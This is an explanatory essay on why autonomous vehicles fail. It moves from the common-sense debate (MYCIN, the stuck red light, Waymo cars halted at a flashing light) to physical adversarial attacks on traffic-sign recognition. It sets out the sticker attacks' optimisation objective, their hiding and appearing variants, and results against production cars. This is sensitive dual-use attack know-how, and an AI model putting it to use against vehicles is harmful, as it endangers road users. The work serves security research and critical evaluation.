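# Why autonomous agents fail for lack of common sense: altered stop signs and unfamiliar situations

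## What does it mean to say that a machine lacks common sense?

An autonomous agent is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person choosing each step. Self-driving cars are the best-known example, and they now drive well on ordinary roads. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Yet learned systems like these also make mistakes that look foolish to people. A network that reads road signs can mistake a stop sign with a few stickers on it for a speed limit sign, and a driverless car can sit at a broken traffic light while the queue behind it grows. Critics often explain both mistakes by saying that the machine lacks common sense. To judge that explanation, we need to know roughly what happens inside such a car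 and, more precisely, what the phrase means.

### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules, each of which passes its output to the next. The raw data comes from sensors. On Waymo's cars, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, lidar measures the three-dimensional shape of the scene with laser light, and radar tracks speed and keeps working in heavy rain, fog or dust. A stored high-definition map is another input. Perception turns all this into a list of objects, such as a cyclist or a parked van, with their positions and speeds. The software that does this is a detector, which finds and labels the objects in a whole scene. (A classifier does the easier task of assigning one label to an image already cropped to the object.) Prediction forecasts where the cyclist and everyone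 else will be over the next several seconds. Planning uses those forecasts to pick a safe and comfortable path, and control converts the path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

Many newer systems merge these steps. Strictly, an end-to-end system is a single neural network, trained all at once, that turns sensor data into steering and acceleration. Tesla moved to this design in 2024, when version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with one network. The term has since become looser, and the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies it to systems that keep some internal structure but whose parts are trained together for the final driving behaviour.

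Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system with two components that feed a decoder. One is a fast component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects. The other is a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text and can reason about a scene in words. The decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path. A separate validation layer then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.

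According to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), tracing a failure to one part is considerably easier in modular systems. When a modular car hits a cyclist, engineers can check whether perception listed the cyclist, but a pure end-to-end network may have no such list.

### Learning from examples, and two ways it goes wrong

These networks learn what a stop sign looks like from many labelled images, not from a written description. After each batch of images, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to move its output closer to the correct labels. A network can learn to drive in the same way through imitation learning, where it receives a recorded scene and predicts what the human driver did with the wheel and pedals. Developers often add reinforcement learning, in which the network drives in simulation and earns a higher score for safe and smooth behaviour.

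A model's training distribution is the range of situations it learned from and how often each occurred. Most of it is ordinary traffic. The rest, which engineers call the long tail, is a very large number of situations that are each rare, though a fleet of cars as a whole meets such situations often. Nebot and Berrio Perez see imitation as weak in the long tail because examples of a given rare event are sparse or absent, and the human drivers in the recordings may have responded to it inconsistently. They expect the reinforcement stage to correct much of this weakness, but add that badly designed rewards and unrealistic simulators can limit the improvement.

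Two kinds of failure follow, and people tend to run them together.

One kind of failure involves a familiar object that someone has slightly altered, such as a stop sign at an ordinary junction. The training data included the right response to a stop sign thousands of times, and a driver would hardly notice the change. Researchers call the change a perturbation. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that the model misreads it but a person does not.

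The second kind of failure occurs in situations that were rare or absent in the training data. The system may label every object correctly and still act badly. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire in the road ahead. The drivable lanes may be clear, so a planner that checks only for free space would continue, whereas a sensible driver would turn round or take another route. Engineers call such situations out-of-distribution. The hard part is telling which of them require a different response, because some are harmless. Brachman, in TechTarget's *How common is commonsense AI?*, repeats a colleague's example of a squirrel at the roadside holding a thimble. Almost no driver has ever seen this, but almost any driver would know at once that it is harmless and carry on.

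Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, offer a reason why networks struggle with this. Networks are very good at learning statistical patterns that link input to output, but they often fail to capture the meaning behind those patterns. In a new situation, a network may extend a pattern based on an irrelevant feature, and its output may still have high confidence. This could explain both the stickered sign and the burning car, which is one reason to suspect that the two failures share a cause. The explanation doesn't settle whether "common sense" is a good name for what is missing.

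### Knowing things and using them

In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2022) define common sense as the ability to effectively use ordinary, everyday knowledge, gained from experience, to pursue ordinary practical goals. They hold that nobody should deploy an autonomous system that lacks it.

The important word in the definition is "ability". Commonsense knowledge is the stock of everyday facts, such as that an elephant does not fit through a doorway or that someone who dies stays dead. *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (Gunning, 2018), written for the US defence research agency DARPA, divides this knowledge into an understanding of how physical objects behave, an understanding of what people want and do, and the common facts that an average adult has picked up. On Brachman and Levesque's view, a machine could store millions of such facts and still have no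 common sense, because common sense is the ability to use the right fact at the right moment. They describe systems that only draw conclusions on request as "fact calculators". The user supplies the question, the goal and the context, and the conclusion does not affect what the system does next.

This distinction matters more now than when they wrote. A current language model can list the likely reasons why a traffic light has stayed red, so facts are less scarce than they were. In the Institute for Experiential AI's *Giving AI Some Common Sense* (2024), Brachman granted that large neural networks already gave some convincingly commonsensical answers. But he argued that common sense as a whole is sensible behaviour, which requires a system to combine many small retrievals of fact in light of its goals.

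The concern that machines lack common sense is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, presented *Programs with Common Sense* in December 1958 (McCarthy, 1960). The paper proposed a program called the advice taker, which would store facts as sentences in a formal language and deduce from them what to do. McCarthy wrote that a program has common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough class of the immediate consequences of what it is told and already knows. In his worked example, a man at his desk at home wants to get to the airport. From premises about where the desk, the car and the airport are, and which places one can walk or drive across, the program should conclude that he should walk to the car and then drive to the airport.

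In the discussion afterwards, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said that the paper belonged in a journal of half-baked ideas. His main objection, a good one, was that even a machine holding millions of facts would need a way to pick out the few that bear on getting to the airport. McCarthy had put that question off to a later paper. More than sixty years later, Brachman and Levesque were still pointing out the same gap between having knowledge and applying it.

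By the 1980s companies and universities were building expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as rules. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called them "brittle", meaning they were hard to extend beyond what their designers had planned for and usually gave no sign of having reached their limits. His example was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections and did about as well as experts working under the same conditions. If a user entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the course ended. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but not the possibility that a patient could die.

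One response was to supply the missing facts. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, observed that people fall back on more and more general knowledge when their specialist knowledge runs out. They set out to build a store of this general knowledge by hand over the following decade, though the project, Cyc, went on far longer. In 2018 Gunning called it impressive but judged that it had never become a generally useful source of common sense, mainly because its precisely defined symbols never quite matched the looser concepts that people use. Brachman and Levesque instead attribute the trouble to the fact that the facts did not belong to an agent with its own goals and a situation to deal with. Both diagnoses may be right.

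### The light that stays red

Brachman and Levesque think drivers, like everyone else, don't need common sense most of the time, because people brush their teeth, walk the dog and drive to work by rote. People turn to common sense first when something unusual interrupts the routine. They recall an earlier case that is close enough, adapt it quickly and move on. They analyze the situation slowly and deliberately only if that fails. In TechTalks' *How to solve AI's "common sense" problem* (2022), Brachman places common sense in neither of the two modes of thought that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous, the fast automatic one and the slow effortful one. Waymo uses those two modes to describe its own architecture. If Brachman is right, a system needs more than a fast part and a slow part, because something must also detect that the routine has broken down.

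Brachman and Levesque's book *Machines like Us* (2022) illustrates a lack of common sense with a story, summarised by the publisher, Penguin Random House. The owner of a fully autonomous car sends it to collect a grocery order. On the way, it meets a traffic light stuck on red and waits there indefinitely, because its rule is to wait for green. The car can avoid obstacles, follow its lane and calculate a route, but none of these abilities helps it deal with a broken light.

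Lights usually change every minute or two, so a person would infer that something is wrong when this one has been red for five minutes, and that waiting is no longer the way to get across. The car does not make this inference. What to do next depends on what is wrong, and Kautz (2023), in a review of *Machines Like Us*, describes two possibilities. If the signal is broken, the driver can make a U-turn, go down a block and cross at the next intersection. But if the date is July 4th and a marching band is approaching, the city has probably closed the street for a parade, and the next intersection may be no better. Then the driver needs a route that never crosses the parade, or a different shop.

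Kautz admires the example but doubts the book's method for handling it. Any surprise has an unlimited number of explanations, and he thinks the reasoning has to use probabilities to choose the most likely one. Without them, programmers would need a tie-breaking rule for every pair of explanations in every circumstance. This objection applies to one way of building common sense, and the car would still need some such ability even if Kautz is right.

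A more practical objection is that an engineer could handle the stuck light in an afternoon by adding a timer that calls for help after three minutes of red. The timer wouldn't help with other unusual situations, though, and Brachman argues in the TechTarget interview that some oddity comes up nearly every day, even if any particular one may happen only once in a lifetime. How far a company can get by patching them one at a time is an empirical question.

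Something close to the story has since happened. In 2026 the Miami Herald described a video from Atlanta in which three Waymo cars stood at the white line before a broken traffic light that was flashing red, blocking the road in one direction. American drivers treat a flashing red light as a stop sign, so they stop and then go when the way is clear. The video doesn't show why the cars stayed there, and there are at least four possible causes.

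The cause may have been poor perception, if the camera network mistook a flashing lamp for a steady one. The system may have lacked knowledge, if neither its written rules nor what it had learned connected a flashing red light with permission to proceed. Or it may have had that knowledge and not applied it, for instance if an onboard language model would have described the situation correctly but its output never changed the plan. The fallback, which is what a system does when it cannot carry on normally, such as slowing, stopping or asking for help, may also have been poor, if the car stopped in a live lane when it could have pulled over. Asking for help can fail too, as it did during a San Francisco power cut when, InsideEVs reported, Waymo's cars flooded the company's remote staff with requests.

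An autonomous system's failure can have four causes: poor perception, missing knowledge, knowledge that the system did not apply, or a poor fallback. Only missing knowledge and unapplied knowledge are plainly failures of common sense as Brachman and Levesque define it. Better cameras or more labelled images might stop a car from misreading a lamp, and a rule about where to stop might keep it from blocking a lane, without giving it any common sense. A car that misreads a stickered stop sign as a high speed limit has poor perception, and if it cannot correct the mistake, it has a problem with knowledge as well. A driver who misread the sign for a moment might still recover, because a high speed limit makes no sense at the mouth of a busy junction.

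## How can a few stickers make a network misread a stop sign?

The stickered stop sign that critics usually mention comes from one experiment. In the summer of 2017, a team from the University of Washington, the University of Michigan, Stony Brook University and the University of California, Berkeley reported putting black and white rectangles on a real stop sign and photographing it from fifteen positions. A network labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in every photograph. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the method and appeared at a computer vision conference in June 2018.

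### Many small changes in one direction

A toy classifier with two labels, "stop" and "speed limit", can show the basic effect using only multiplication and addition. Its input is a grid of pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight learned in training and adds the results to get a score. A positive score means "stop" and a negative score means "speed limit". A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a confidence in "stop". A score of +3 gives 95%, 0 gives 50%, and −1 gives 27%.

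Suppose a network gives a clean stop sign a score of +3, and stickers then cover 100 of the sign's pixels. Each of those pixels has a small weight, either +0.05 or −0.05. Black stickers lower the brightness by 0.8 where the weight is positive, and white stickers raise it by 0.8 where the weight is negative. Either way, each pixel lowers the score by 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, which is too little to change the label on its own. Together, the 100 pixels lower the score by 4, from +3 to −1. Confidence in "stop" falls from 95% to 27%, and the label changes.

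Random paint would do far less than the stickers, which work because every change pushes the score in the same direction. If a vandal painted the same 100 pixels black or white without knowing the weights, roughly half the changes would raise the score and half would lower it. The typical net change would be about 0.4, and even if that made "stop" less likely, the classifier would still be 93% confident in it.

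A real network has many layers, and the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so no fixed list of weights gives each pixel's effect. But the calculus that developers use to train the network also gives, for any particular image, the direction in which a small change to each pixel would move the output. An attacker uses these directions to adjust the image without changing the network, then recalculates and adjusts again. This is easier with access to the network's inner workings (a white-box attack) than without it (a black-box attack).

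### The published objective

Before 2017, most work on adversarial examples altered digital images pixel by pixel. As a threat to cars this was a little odd, because anyone who could rewrite the camera's pixels could simply substitute another picture. Someone at the roadside can change only the sign, and the camera will see it from a distance and an angle that keep changing. Eykholt and colleagues wrote these restrictions into a single formula. A computer then searched for the perturbation, δ, that made the total as small as possible:

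λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(M·δ) + average over *i* of J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y\* )

The first term measures the size of the change. δ lists how much each pixel changes, the double bars give the overall size of δ, and λ sets how much that size counts relative to the other terms. A larger λ makes the change fainter. The team raised λ when altering a right-turn sign because they wanted the result to look like a faded arrow.

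M is the mask, a grid of ones and zeros with the same dimensions as the image. Multiplying the perturbation by M erases it wherever the mask is zero. This keeps the changes on the sign and off the trees and buildings behind it, which an attacker doesn't control. The mask also let the team choose a shape that passers-by would take for vandalism. They tried the words "LOVE" and "HATE", and later plain rectangles. The rectangles worked better, probably because they covered the parts of the sign that most influenced the label, while some of the lettering covered parts that mattered less.

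NPS stands for non-printability score. The team borrowed it from earlier research on patterned spectacle frames that mislead face recognition. It compares each colour in the perturbation with the colours a printer can produce. The further a colour is from anything printable, the more it adds to the score, and an exact match adds nothing. Without this term, the search could settle on colours that can't be printed.

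The last term produces the misreading. Here f is the classifier and y\* is the label the attacker wants, such as "speed limit 45". J measures error, as in training, and is low when the classifier gives y\* high confidence. Each xᵢ is a different image of the stop sign. Some are real photographs taken at various distances, at various angles and in different light, and others are copies that software has cropped, brightened or distorted. Tᵢ fits the perturbation to each image, so that if the sign appears rotated, the stickers rotate with it. The formula averages the error over all these images.

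That average allows the effect to persist as the camera moves. A perturbation fitted to one photograph depends on particular pixels. When the car is ten feet closer, the sign is larger in the picture, the stickers cover different pixels with different weights, and the small changes may cancel out.

The toy classifier shows how averaging avoids this. Suppose two patterns are each viewed from five positions. The first lowers the score by 6 when seen from one position and has no effect from the other four. The second lowers it by 4 from all five. The first has the larger effect in its best photograph, but it changes the label in only one of the five views, while the second changes it in every view. With the usual error measure (the negative logarithm of the confidence in "speed limit"), the average error is about 2.4 for the first pattern and 0.3 for the second, so a search that minimises the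 average chooses the second. In practice this favours large, solid patches over fine speckle, because a patch has much the same effect when it shifts by a few pixels. The chosen pattern may still fail from a viewpoint unlike those in the sample.

### Two small networks and a parking lot

The team built both classifiers they attacked. They trained the first on the 17 most common signs in LISA, a collection of American road sign images, and it labelled 91% of its test images correctly. They trained the second on a German collection, but replaced its stop signs with American ones because they had no German stop signs for the physical tests. This network was 95.7% accurate on its test images and 99.4% accurate on 181 of the team's own photographs of stop signs. Both networks were small and took images of only 32 by 32 pixels.

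In the stationary test, the camera was placed at fifteen combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet from the sign and at up to 60 degrees at the closest distance. A misreading counted only if the network had correctly read a clean sign from the same position. In the drive-by test, the team mounted a smartphone on a car and drove straight towards the sign from about 250 feet away, at up to 20 mph. They then cropped every tenth frame to the sign and gave the crops to the classifier. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, gives the raw counts and adds that the setting was a mostly empty parking lot and that a team member held the sign. The table shows how often each network gave the wrong label the team had aimed for, which was "speed limit 45" on the first network and "speed limit 80" on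 the second.

| Network | Change to the stop sign | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| American signs | Poster over the whole sign | 15 of 15 (100%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |
| American signs | "LOVE HATE" stickers | 10 of 15 (66.7%) | no test |
| American signs | Black and white rectangles | 15 of 15 (100%) | 28 of 33 (84.8%) |
| German signs, American stop signs | Black and white rectangles | 12 of 15 (80%) | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |

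Both networks read clean stop signs correctly in the comparison tests. The drive-by attacks with rectangles failed mainly within about five feet of the sign. According to the paper, a car would have no time to react at that distance, and the perturbation was not designed for such close views.

These high percentages come from small samples. The 33 frames came from two recordings of one sign, and neighbouring frames look much alike, so they amount to far fewer than 33 independent trials. The first network read the clean sign as "stop" with an average confidence of 96.8%, but when it misread the sign with rectangles as "speed limit 45", its confidence averaged only 62.4% and never reached 80%. A rule that ignored any reading below 80% would have discarded all fifteen misreadings while keeping nearly all the correct ones. The same rule would have helped little with the second network, where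 ten of the twelve intended misreadings had a confidence above 80% and several reached 99%.

The attack also worked on objects other than road signs, and on a much larger network than the team's own two small sign classifiers. The team designed stickers for a microwave oven and a coffee mug and tested them on Inception-v3, which other researchers had trained on everyday objects. With a sticker on the microwave, the network's top label was "phone" from nine of ten positions. With a sticker on the mug, it labelled the mug a cash machine from ten of fourteen positions, and "mug" was never its top label.

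### No car misread the sign

The attack was white-box, meaning that the researchers had the complete architecture and all the internal numbers of the networks they attacked. They left black-box attacks as an open question. They defended the white-box approach on the grounds that defences should be able to withstand the strongest attacker, and that someone might be able to reconstruct a close copy of a car's network by reverse engineering. The second reason was a conjecture that the experiment did not test.

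The researchers also cropped each image by hand, so the classifier never had to find the sign in a street scene. When they later used partly random crops that still contained most of the sign, the rectangles produced the intended wrong label in 70% of cases on the first network and 60% on the second. They produced a wrong label of any kind in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. Careful cropping had evidently helped the attack produce a particular label, but it mattered less for causing an error of any kind.

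Finally, the tests did not involve any production car's own sign-reading system. The car in the parking lot only carried a phone, and the network's labels did not control its brakes or accelerator.

Much of the press described the work as an attack on self-driving cars. On 4 August 2017, Autoblog (2017) reported that researchers had figured out how to hack them. SC Media's *Subtle manipulation of street signs can fool self-driving cars, researchers report* gave the 100% figure as the rate at which the researchers had tricked such cars. Car Throttle's *Self-Driving Cars Could Be Fooled Into Dangerous Manoeuvres* went furthest, claiming that the team had hacked an unnamed manufacturer's driving software and tested the signs on that. By contrast, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Modules* (2017), from Tech Policy Lab, a University of Washington laboratory involved in the work,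 explains that the researchers fed photographs into their own road sign classifier. However, the same article opens with the question of whether graffiti could convey a hidden message to "your car", so the connection to cars did not come from the press alone.

As early as September 2017, Morris (2017) reported in Fortune, in *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars*, that the demonstration had not used any commercial system. He quoted the researchers, who wrote in their own list of questions and answers that the attack "would most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving cars". An undated open textbook from eCampusOntario still makes the error of citing tests in which stickers cause autonomous vehicle systems to mistake a stop sign for a 45 mph sign.

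Autoblog's article included a reply from Tarek El-Gaaly, a scientist at the self-driving startup Voyage. He said that a car could check a sign against its location, since highway speeds make no sense in a built-up area, and could compare data from several cameras and lidar. The experiment tested only how the network labeled the sign, so we can't tell from it whether any car in 2017 would have caught the error this way.

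### The dispute over detectors

Jiajun Lu, Hussein Sibai, Evan Fabry and David Forsyth at the University of Illinois raised a more technical objection. They had already argued in July 2017 that a moving camera would defeat such attacks. For *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), they printed altered stop signs on ordinary office paper, photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and ran the photographs through YOLO, a widely used detector. With one common type of perturbation, YOLO found the altered signs 45% as often as clean ones at the shorter distance and 96% as often at the longer one. The researchers concluded that distance destroys the effect and that a car approaching the sign would read it correctly most of the time.

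The July evidence was weak. At the longer distance, YOLO found only 28% of the clean printed signs, so a perturbation had little room to lower the detection rate further. One of the attacks on a classifier became more effective with distance. The experiments also used perturbations computed from a single image, without averaging over views. The results give reason to doubt that kind of perturbation, but they are little evidence about one designed to keep working as the camera moves.

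Their second paper was much harder to dismiss. In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran the sticker team's own photographs and videos through two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, 2017). Both detectors found every altered stop sign in the photographs. In the videos, they detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (December 2017) also reports that Faster R-CNN reliably detects the 2017 signs.

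Lu and colleagues argued that a road sign classifier is needed only as part of a detector, because a car's camera does not deliver neat close-ups of signs. They also thought that cropping had made the attack look more robust than it was. Cutting out the sign and resizing it to a standard square removes most of the variation in distance and angle before the classifier receives the image. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign, and the box rarely fits exactly, so the stickers appear in slightly different places within it. Resolution may also matter, because an attacker has few pixels to overcome in a 32-by-32 image, whereas each YOLO prediction draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels and on some of the surroundings.

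Lu and colleagues were right that the original signs did not fool standard detectors. Their explanation is less certain, because the sticker team had tailored those signs to two particular classifiers. A perturbation tailored to one network often works less well on another, whether or not the second is a detector. The test could not show whether the signs failed because the new networks were detectors or because they were different networks. Lu and colleagues said only that nobody had yet built a physical example that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

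Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues reported in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) that stickers designed to fool the object detector YOLO kept it from detecting a stop sign until the camera was close. Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues put that distance at about three or four feet in a blog post, *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (2017).

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) explains how the attack's objective had to change to fool a detector. The version of YOLO attacked in the paper divides the image into a 19 by 19 grid and proposes five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 in total. Because one confident box is enough to detect the sign, the new objective takes the highest probability of "stop sign" in any box, and the search tries to push it below the level at which the detector reports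 an object.

Their first attempts failed as soon as the sign moved from its original place in the image, much as Lu and colleagues would have predicted. The team then placed and rotated the sign at random during the search, which extended the earlier average to cover position as well. Speckled patterns faded with distance, so they also replaced the size term with one that penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels.

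A hiding attack makes a detector miss a real sign. In each test, the team filmed a stop sign from 30 feet away until it left the picture, then counted the frames in which the detector missed it.

| Detector | Setting | Poster | Two stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 (white-box) | Indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2 (white-box) | Outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN (black-box) | Indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
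| Faster R-CNN (black-box) | Outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

The YOLO results show that a physical pattern can hide a stop sign from a standard detector in most frames. The patterns, which the team had designed for YOLO, were less effective against Faster R-CNN. When the team ran the same videos through that detector, it missed the sign in fewer than one outdoor frame in five. The stickers may not have caused all of those misses. The paper gives no matching rate for a clean sign, and this version of Faster R-CNN reported an object only when it was at least 80% confident, compared with YOLO's usual threshold of 25%.

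The team also tried an appearing attack, which makes a detector report a sign that isn't there. When they put patterned stickers on a cupboard and an office wall, YOLO reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The team called these results preliminary. *ShapeShifter* (2018) describes an attack aimed directly at Faster R-CNN. A person would probably notice the changes to the sign but still recognise it as a stop sign.

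Neither side had tested a whole car. Eykholt and colleagues noted that a vehicle would normally act on a majority of frames rather than a single one, and left open whether their attack would work against a complete control system. Later researchers, including a team at UC Irvine (2025), studied that question in cars already on sale.

A simpler objection applies even if the attack works perfectly. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that designing such stickers takes a lot of effort and expertise, while anyone can put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down. Wind blows signs over, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. A self-driving car has to handle all of this safely, so its designers must already plan for a stop sign that the detector misses. This is a good argument against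 treating stickers as the main danger on the road. It is less convincing when the stickers make the car detect a false speed limit, because that gives the car a wrong instruction instead of only removing a right one. A bag over a sign is also much more likely to attract a road crew than a few stickers that look like graffiti.

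## Do altered signs fool the cars people actually drive?

In the few published tests on production cars, stickers meant to hide a real sign have mostly failed, while false signs have fooled the cars much more often. This may be partly due to ordinary engineering that has little to do with how well the cars' networks recognise signs.

Most of these tests concern traffic sign recognition, which detects road signs by camera. Some cars only show the sign to the driver, while others also act on it, so a misreading can cause anything from a wrong dashboard icon to sudden acceleration. Manufacturers don't publish their networks, so attackers have to work without seeing inside them, which is called a black-box attack. They usually design a pattern on a public model and hope it also works on the car.

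### Four cars on a rooftop

Wang, Xie and colleagues ran the broadest test so far in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which they presented at a security conference in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four recent models from brands that sell well in the United States. To protect the manufacturers, they name five candidates (the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson) but don't say which four they used. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, which gave the team five pairings of car and sign.

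Wang and colleagues chose three hiding attacks that had already worked in physical tests on models they were not designed on. These were the detector attack by Eykholt and colleagues, a 2019 attack by Zhao and colleagues, and a 2022 attack by Jia and colleagues. None of the inventors had released their code, so the team rebuilt the attacks from the papers with the inventors' advice. They designed each pattern twice, once with the detector YOLO v5 standing in for the car's unknown network and once with Faster R-CNN. Three attacks, two stand-ins and five pairings made 30 combinations, and the team tried each one three times.

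The tests took place on the roof of an empty parking structure on sunny afternoons. A driver started about 50 metres from a stop sign or a 25 mph sign and approached it at 5 mph. The attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

Every car displayed the clean signs in every run. With the stickers on, 28 of the 30 combinations never hid the sign, so the attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% on research models. The attack by Jia and colleagues, which had reportedly fooled an unnamed production car in 2022, failed on all four cars.

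The remaining two combinations, the Eykholt attack designed on Faster R-CNN and the Zhao attack designed on YOLO v5, worked in all three runs. They hid the stop sign from the car that recognised both stop signs and speed limit signs, but neither attack ever hid the speed limit sign from it.

All the failures behind the 6.67% came from one function of one car, so the figure isn't a miss rate for each car. That function also did worse than the research models had. The Eykholt attack had carried over to another research model only 18.9% of the time, but one version of it hid the stop sign from this car in all three runs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms or used an older network, but they couldn't inspect it to check.

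Three runs are also very few. An attack that works 37% of the time would still succeed in all three runs about 5% of the time, and one that works 63% of the time would fail in all three about as often. The team stopped at three because each car took more than two hours, and the sunlight would have changed during a much longer session. I would put less weight on their estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, because it adds up the total sales of all five candidate brands and so assumes that every car of a brand reads signs as the tested model does.

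### Cars that keep a sign in memory

Wang and colleagues found that the attacks probably did so badly because of how the cars store signs. They parked each car, showed it a sign at the roadside ahead for one to three seconds, and hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds. Then they drove the car past the spot where the sign had been.

In every run, three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after a full minute. They kept it until they had passed its position, whereas ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most. The researchers call this spatial memorization. A stop sign stayed on the display until the car had passed the spot. A speed limit appeared only at that point, which makes sense because a new limit applies from the sign onwards.

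Storing detected signs is useful even without an attacker, because the driver still has to stop if a lorry blocks the view of a stop sign that the car has already detected. But it also means that a hiding attack must work at every moment when the car could detect and store the sign, since one clear view defeats it. An appearing attack has to work only once, because the car then stores the false sign as it would a real one.

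Suppose that the approach to a sign contains *n* such moments, and that the result at one moment has no effect on the result at the next. If a hiding attack succeeds at moment *i* with probability pᵢ, and an appearing attack does so with probability qᵢ, their chances over the whole approach are:

Hiding: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Appearing: 1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₙ)

Over ten independent moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each one works at all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An appearing attack needs to work only once to get its sign onto the display. If it works 10% of the time at each moment, it fails at all ten with the same probability, 0.9¹⁰, so it succeeds about 65% of the time, nearly twice as often as the hiding attack.

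A hiding attack has to work at every moment and an appearing attack only once, so if both are equally likely to work at each moment, the appearing attack is at least as likely to succeed overall. With five moments and an independent 50% chance at each, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and appearing 97%.

Earlier researchers had usually reported the average success over all video frames, which hides this difference. Wang and colleagues recalculated the results for the three hiding attacks, this time white-box, on the models the attacks originally targeted.

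| Hiding attack on a stop sign | Average over all distances | Weakest five-metre stretch | Allowing for memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

The Eykholt attack hid the sign almost perfectly from 20 to 30 metres away, but between 5 and 10 metres it worked in only one frame in ten, which would give a car with a memory plenty of chances to store the sign. Zhao and colleagues designed both a hiding attack and an appearing attack. The hiding attack was about three times as effective when averaged over frames, but the appearing attack did better once the calculation allowed for memory, at 87.6% against 45.1%.

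These adjusted figures are less precise than they look. The number of chances a car gets to detect the sign depends on how far away it can detect it, how fast it is going, and how long it needs to store a detection. The team knew only that one second was long enough to store one. At 30 mph, a car covers the last 30 metres in about 2.2 seconds. If storing a sign takes a full second, the car gets about two chances, and an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each chance would succeed overall 79% of the time. If storing takes a twentieth of a second, the car gets about 45 chances, and the same attack would succeed less than 1% of the time. Wang and colleagues averaged over that range.

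The assumption that the moments are independent is also doubtful, especially when they are a twentieth of a second apart and the camera's view has hardly changed. If an attack always either worked at all ten moments or failed at all ten, the hiding attack in the earlier example would still succeed 90% of the time and the appearing attack 10%. When a real car approaches a sign, the success rates presumably fall between these figures and the ones that assume independence.

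Memory can't fully explain the rooftop results either. The one car that showed no sign of memory, which recognised only stop signs, resisted all six patterns, while the car that missed the stop sign did have a memory. For those two cars, whether the patterns worked on an unfamiliar network must have mattered more. The low speed may also have helped the cars. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with under four seconds at 30 mph, so the cars on the roof had far longer to get one good view than they would on a road.

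In UC Irvine's announcement, Wang said that the memory makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". The team based that conclusion on calculations, since its tests on the cars covered only hiding a sign. The announcement also said the stickers could confuse self-driving vehicles, but all four cars were ordinary consumer models and the test measured only what they displayed.

### False signs on the dashboard

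Later in 2025, Ma, Wang and colleagues introduced an attack method called DiffSign and tested it on two production cars from leading brands (*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*).

DiffSign uses an image generator that turns random noise into a picture matching a text description. It places the picture in a street scene, measures how confidently the YOLO v5 detector finds the target sign in it, and adjusts the starting noise to raise that confidence. A second score keeps the picture close to a description, such as "with a ghost on it", that omits the words describing a real sign. After many rounds, the picture looks something like a logo or graffiti, but the detector identifies it as a stop sign or a speed limit sign.

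The earlier attacks adjusted pixels directly, and their patterns tended to work on only one network. In a digital comparison, the appearing attack by Zhao and colleagues worked in 98.6% of images on the detector they designed it for, but in no more than about 20% on any of seven others. DiffSign's success rate averaged 82.7% across all eight detectors.

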